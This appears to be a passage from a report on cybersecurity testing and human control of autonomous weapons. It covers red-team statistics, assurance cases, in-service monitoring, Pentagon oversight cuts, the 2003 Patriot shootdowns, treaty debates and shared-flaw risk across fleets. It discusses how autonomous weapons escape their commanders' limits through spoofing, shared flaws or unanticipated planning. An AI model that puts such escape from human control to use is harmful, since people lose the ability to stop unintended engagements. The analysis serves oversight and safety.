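The Pentagon has recently focused more on weapons and operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as engines and fuel pumps). Bernstein (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, that defence leaders were working to secure old hardware as part of a department-wide push. This work could fill a gap in the earlier tests, which generally did not target industrial control systems.

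### What 300 trials can show

Suppose testers present the interceptor with 300 randomly chosen situations, and it never fires outside its limits. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the rate is higher, the chance is even smaller. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* trials without a failure, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

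The testers' limit of 1 per cent holds only for random situations, and an adversary can choose the situation. Suppose one radar return in a billion triggers a flaw that makes the interceptor fire. The 300 trials would almost certainly not include that return, and it might never occur in ordinary use. But an adversary who discovers it can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent.

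A similar calculation can be made for the search itself. Suppose a red team finds usable flaws at a constant average rate of *λ* (lambda) per day. The chance that it finds nothing in *T* days is

*e*^(−*λT*).

After *T* days without success, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that *λ* is below about 3/*T*. For a 15-day test this limit is 0.2 a day, so an equally skilled enemy might need only five days on average to succeed. The red team would have to search without success for about 28 years to show with the same confidence that such an enemy had less than a 10 per cent chance of success in a year.

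In practice, red teams do not find flaws at a constant rate. They usually find the easy ones first, and a new technique can suddenly make an old weapon vulnerable. But the calculation still shows why a short red-team test is much better at revealing that a weapon is insecure than at certifying that it is secure.

### Evidence that holds up better against an adversary

Test coverage measures how much of the code, the requirements or the attack surface the tests have exercised. It is most useful for showing what testers have missed, such as the interceptor's maintenance port if they have attacked only its radio and camera. But high coverage can be misleading. Tests at distances up to 20 km could run every line of the decision program and still miss a wrap-around error that appears only beyond 65,535 m.

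A red team's failure to break into a system, as in DARPA's HACMS tests, is informative only if the test report states how many testers there were, what skills and access they had, and how long they tried.

Two teams that work separately can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also half of all the flaws, there are about 20. The teams have found 16 different ones, so about four remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

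Where engineers have proved part of the software correct, testers can concentrate on what the proof leaves out.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines such evidence into an argument. Engineers state a claim about the weapon, divide it into smaller claims and attach the evidence and assumptions for each. The main claim for the interceptor could be that it fires only within its commander's limits, even when attacked by an enemy who has captured another interceptor but has no commander's key. The assumptions behind the security goal are a natural choice for the smaller claims.

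| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The stored limits are genuine and current | Tests with forged orders, inspection of every route to the memory | Jamming may block a newer order |
| The estimate is good enough | Spoofing tests, field trials of the recognition model, a second sensor | Testers cannot try every deception |
| The check controls the trigger | Proofs of separation, inspection of the firing circuit, tests of the monitor | Someone may have altered a chip in the factory |

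The argument also helps a programme decide where to spend money. Suppose reviewers judge that the three claims have a 1, 10 and 1 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 12 per cent. Making the first and third claims certain would reduce this only to 10 per cent, so the programme should work on the estimate in the second claim. However, the percentages would be expert judgements, and an enemy might undermine several claims at once.

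An assurance case can also create false confidence if its writers assume the conclusion from the start. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe.

GAO found a similar attitude in 2018, when officials who were confident in their systems' security cited lists of controls instead of test results. One system restricted what each user could do, but it sent internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and bypass the restriction. It helps to have an independent reviewer look for reasons the argument might fail.

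### Monitoring and retesting in service

A test result applies to one version of a weapon and the attacks testers knew about at the time. In 2018 the Pentagon had no permanent process for periodically assessing the cybersecurity of weapons in service, according to the Government Accountability Office. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for testing to continue beyond the acquisition phase. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, now recommends collecting cyber data throughout a weapon's service.

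The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would legally require the military to monitor weapons continuously and identify changes in their design or surroundings that call for new tests or another legal review. This is meant to maintain confidence that a weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist unauthorised interference. A new enemy transmitter near the base could therefore require a retest even if nobody had changed the interceptor.

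Engineers can automate some tests, such as sending the weapon forged orders, and repeat them after every update. A red team cannot return that often, so engineers have to judge which changes justify another assessment. Separation between programs also reduces the retesting needed, because after an update to the camera driver alone, testers can concentrate on the images it supplies.

A new recognition model needs broader testing because retraining can change any of its weights. Its overall accuracy could rise from 95 to 96 per cent while the weapon becomes more dangerous, because the model now mistakes 1 crewed aircraft in 100 for a drone instead of 1 in 1,000. Testers therefore need to rerun the whole set of test images, including deceptive ones, and compare the results for each class with the old model's.

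Monitoring can also show when an unchanged model no longer suits its surroundings. Suppose the interceptor normally refuses to classify 2 per cent of objects, but one winter week it refuses 18 out of 200. At the old rate, the crew would expect about four, and 18 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million such weeks. The crew needs to find the cause, which might be snow, a new type of aircraft or an enemy testing the interceptor's reactions.

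The HALO Act would also require records of targeting and of operators' actions, in enough detail to review an engagement afterwards. The interceptor can protect old records by including the hash of each entry in the next one and regularly sending the latest hash to the base. If an intruder changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. This method does not stop a compromised computer from recording false information. People also have to read the records. In several tests that GAO reviewed, the logs showed the testers' activity but no operator had looked at them.

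Secrecy makes it harder for weapons programmes to learn from each other's problems. GAO reported in 2018 that officials who assessed weapons' vulnerabilities were not allowed to share the details with other programmes, so designers could repeat a flaw that others had already found. The military has good reason to hide these details from enemies, and the same conflict between secrecy and sharing would affect the central incident collections proposed in Congress.

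If a flaw appears at a random time and the HALO Act's next quarterly cyber test finds it, the average delay is about six and a half weeks. But if the repair takes nine months, two or three more tests may find the same flaw before the repair is finished. Testing fifty weapons quarterly would also require 200 tests a year, almost three times the number of assessments that the Cyber Assessment Program supported in fiscal 2025. Most would probably have to be automated checks, with full red-team assessments reserved for major changes.

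### Fewer overseers and faster fielding

The office that oversees operational testing has become much smaller. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program went from 10 posts to 5, then back to 9. The team for land weapons, which had 19 posts, still had only 5.

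Security testing has therefore lost less than the totals suggest, but other teams also help decide whether a weapon's tests are adequate. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their background and lacked expertise in overseeing electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but identified no case where this had happened.

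The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so removing them did not reduce scrutiny. However, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the staff cuts also limit oversight of the growing category of programmes on faster acquisition routes.

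The department has reasons for wanting a faster process. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the test office's work, but its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggled to deliver technologies quickly and within budget. DOT&E wants to combine tests by manufacturers, developers and operational testers to avoid duplication and find vulnerabilities while they are cheaper to fix. In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The department accepted 7 of that review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1. GAO and the department therefore agree on much of the method, but early testing also needs enough qualified people.

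The pressure is greatest for uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that cheap, mass-produced drones could defeat expensive older weapons. The command's mission is to build such weapons rapidly and at low cost. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The military argument for speed is serious, because a drone that arrives after the enemy has changed tactics may be useless. But if thousands of drones share the same software, one missed flaw could affect them all.

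A weapon fielded quickly must still be tested. The Pentagon requires developmental cyber tests of all its systems, including prototypes, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. Tabletop exercises and automated tests can fit into a short schedule more easily than a long red-team assessment. If the base needs its interceptor before that assessment is complete, the commander could first limit it to a radius of 2 km, away from civilian air routes, and extend the radius to 5 km only after the red team has attacked the weapon and engineers have fixed the flaws the team found.

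## What security leaves unsolved about human control

Securing a weapon does not guarantee human control over it, because a weapon can pass every security test and still fire at something nobody wanted to hit. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The published investigations do not attribute either loss to enemy interference. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses these cases to examine how autonomous weapons could cause catastrophic accidents.

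### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. They followed their self-defence rules and fired. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot.

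The computer recognised such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado beginning its descent also fit them. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The Tornado also did not answer the battery's identification signal. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device that replies automatically to a coded radio query. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

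Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a form of authentication. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is weak evidence that it is hostile. In Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). If 1 per cent of those flights failed to reply, there would be 40 friendly flights without a reply for every enemy missile.

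After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, describes how the system still shot down a second friendly aircraft. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18.

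Protection against intruders would not have prevented either loss, because nobody had tampered with the classification criteria or the launch settings. In both cases the weapon's estimate was wrong, although no adversary had falsified it. In the second, the officer in charge also gave the order to ready the launchers without realising what the weapon would do. A signature on that order would only have confirmed that it came from the officer.

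Tests had already revealed the classification problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers had not fully corrected it and that crews did not learn about it in training. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

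Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. However, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights near some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such chances, each with a one in a million probability of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two.

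### Mistaken limits and unlawful orders

In April 1999, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates in Serbia where headquarters believed there was a radar. One crew member steered it using video from a camera in its nose. Scharre recounts that the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field. Even a weapon secure against hacking would probably have hit the church if it had flown to its authorised coordinates.

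Limits that were right at launch can also become wrong. The Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. If a ceasefire begins during that time, or enemy soldiers move a radar next to a hospital, the radar still matches the weapon's stored target profile. A shorter time limit or a timely abort can reduce this danger.

Security is even less help against a commander who abuses genuine authority. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack every truck on a road full of refugees. The order could pass all five authentication checks, and the weapon would carry it out. Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and a crew that fires by hand can refuse. Strong security can make refusal harder, because anti-tamper hardware also blocks a technician with good reason to disable the weapon.

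Designers can preserve some ability to refuse by letting any crew member abort, requiring a second signature for attacks in populated areas and building in a list of protected sites. Records that a commander cannot edit would help prosecutors afterwards. But none of these measures can determine whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because that depends on the military value of the attack as well as who is nearby.

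### What hackability implies for policy

Hacking features in many arguments for restricting autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make these weapons "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime. Its best argument is that experience with autonomous weapons under current restrictions is poor evidence that they would be safe without them. Militaries generally use the weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and people supervise almost all of them. The ICRC sees these restrictions eroding as militaries develop swarms and offensive weapons, and wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and limits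 others.

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since 2012, mainly argues that machines lack the judgement to apply the law of war, and that courts would often be unable to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings. Hacking makes the second problem worse, because a commander can blame an unknown intruder. But both objections would still apply if nobody could hack the weapon, so better engineering alone cannot answer them.

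The usual reply to the hacking argument is that crewed and remotely operated weapons are vulnerable too. GAO's 2018 review supports this, and a remotely operated weapon also depends on its radio link. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the American research organisation CNA, says that common fears about AI weapons overlook the wider process through which militaries use force. It judged that these commonly feared problems posed little real risk to civilians and friendly forces, but it was published before the war in Ukraine made AI-guided drones common.

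The digital rights group EFF (2018) countered that AI would have to run on insecure computing platforms until those platforms improved, and called this a "grave concern" for autonomous and partially autonomous weapons. Verified kernels and AI-written proofs have since weakened this argument for the software they cover, but they have not made recognition models harder to deceive.

Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that every weapon with software has vulnerabilities, but argues that autonomy makes attacks more serious. An attack may go unnoticed for longer because the operators are further away and interact with the weapon less. A single hijacking could also force a military to ground a whole class of weapons while it investigated.

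Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. Suppose two compromised launchers can each fire every five seconds, and their crews need 30 seconds to recognise a problem. If one launcher chooses its own targets, it could fire six times before its crew reacts. If the other needs approval for each shot, its crew has a chance to stop even the first. Scharre recommends combining people and automation where possible, but he accepts that faster weapons may have military advantages and does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

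Russia and the United States have long held that existing law is sufficient. Their best argument is that autonomy can also protect civilians, and that the law already restricts careless use of any weapon, including one that is easy to hack. In a 2018 paper to the UN expert group, the United States cited more accurate targeting and munitions that destroy or disable themselves as ways autonomy can protect civilians. A broad ban could prevent these improvements. However, general rules leave each government to decide how much security is enough.

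The November 2026 review conference did not settle the dispute. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed treaty negotiations, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The 128 countries will continue talks until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

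Almost every modern weapon can be hacked, but an intruder may be able to do more harm with an autonomous one before anyone intervenes. This potential for greater harm is a better reason to treat autonomous weapons differently than hackability alone. Rules could therefore be stricter for weapons that have a longer range, carry more ammunition, are deployed in larger numbers or are harder for people to interrupt. A base defence gun with a soldier at the off switch would then face lighter rules than a long-range drone that nobody can recall.

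### A thousand weapons with one flaw

The number of weapons matters because they may all run the same software. Suppose an army deploys 1,000 interceptors for a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing outside its limits. If these failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Now suppose instead that the interceptors share one flaw, and an adversary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting it in all of them. The expected number is still one, but either all 1,000 interceptors fail or none do.

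| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 10 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A thousand wrong engagements in one night could start a war, while the same number spread over many years probably would not. A shared flaw also gives less warning. Independent failures are likely to appear one at a time, so engineers can investigate them, but a fleet with a shared flaw may have a perfect record until all its weapons fail together. An adversary also has more reason to search for a flaw that works against 1,000 weapons. If the extra effort raised the chance of a successful attack to 1 in 100, the expected number of failures among those weapons would rise to 10.

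Using different programs limits how many weapons one flaw can affect. If the army divided its interceptors equally among four independent programs, each flaw would affect only 250 of them. The chance of losing at least one group would rise to about 4 in 1,000, but losing all four would be extremely unlikely. In practice, different programs often share weaknesses. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Four programs also need four sets of tests and patches, and Vignard notes that uniform standards make it easier for weapons to work together.

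Staged release, in which the army installs an update on a few weapons first, works best against accidents. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears on 1 in 100 days of operation. If ten of 1,000 interceptors use it for 30 days, there is a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that the fault appears before the rest receive the update. But an adversary who knows about a flaw can wait to exploit it until every interceptor has it. Staging also delays security patches. Commanders can limit exposure further by activating only 100 interceptors at a time. The separate runtime monitors on the other 900 would then keep their launchers locked, unless the monitors also shared a flaw.

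Human supervision adds a different kind of diversity because, Scharre argues, thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. In 1983 a computer warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov of five American missiles. He judged that a real first strike would involve more than five and correctly reported a malfunction, partly because he used knowledge that the computer did not have. If 1,000 operators each faced one wrong shot and had a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, about 100 shots would get through instead of all 1,000.

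People who share the same screens and training may make the same mistake, though, as the Patriot cases suggest. An operator may also have too many weapons to supervise. If one operator watches 50 interceptors and needs ten seconds to stop each, stopping them all takes more than eight minutes. A single command could stop all 50, but an enemy who forged it would disarm them all.

An automatic cap on shots works even if no one notices the problem. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that war has no regulator who can stop both sides. An army could still build a cap into its own weapons. If each interceptor's monitor allowed two shots before a person had to reset it, 1,000 compromised interceptors could fire at most 2,000 times. An enemy could use decoys to trigger the cap before a real attack, so a base likely to face large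 waves of drones would need a higher cap or a crew ready to reset it.

### Weapons that learn or plan

Commanders could set limits more confidently if they knew in advance what a weapon would do. Predicting that is hard even for a recognition model that has stopped learning, because testers can try only some of the images it might receive.

A model that continues to learn in the field is even less predictable. Vignard notes that such learning complicates legal review, because the weapon keeps changing after reviewers approve it. Learning also conflicts with a basic security measure, because if an interceptor checks its model's weights against a signed manifest, any learned change looks like tampering. The army can avoid this by collecting recordings, retraining the model at home, testing it and signing a new version. But this delays updates, which matters when an enemy changes tactics every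 few weeks.

Planning software creates a related problem because it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and it may choose one its designers did not anticipate. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human". Such surprises can be useful, but Vignard warns that operators who are used to them lose one way of noticing that someone has tampered with a weapon.

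Limits can partly replace prediction. Let *J* be the set of situations in which firing would be justified, and *S(c)*, as before, the situations that the commander's limits permit. If

*S(c)* ⊆ *J*,

every permitted shot is justified, and the commander does not need to predict which target the weapon will choose. This condition is realistic for an interceptor that shoots only at small, fast drones over an empty range. It is much harder to meet in a town, where a shot may be justified only if nobody is inside a building, and the weapon has no way of knowing.

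Tighter limits on area and time also give a weapon fewer chances to make mistakes. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only against a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than 30 times as long, so it is more likely to encounter a radar its users did not mean to attack. If misleading objects appear at a constant rate across an area, the number a weapon encounters is proportional to area multiplied by time. Reducing the base interceptor's radius from 5 km to 2 km and its window from 30 minutes to five would cut that number by a factor of about 37.

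Limits on each shot may still permit a harmful combination of shots. A planner could attack so many lawful targets that a small clash becomes a large one. Scharre also describes an armed drone on patrol during a crisis, before fighting has begun. It could find a target of the permitted type and start a war that its commanders were trying to avoid. A limit on the total number of shots would not prevent this, because one shot could be enough. In that situation, the commander needs a rule that the drone may not fire until a person has authorised the first engagement.
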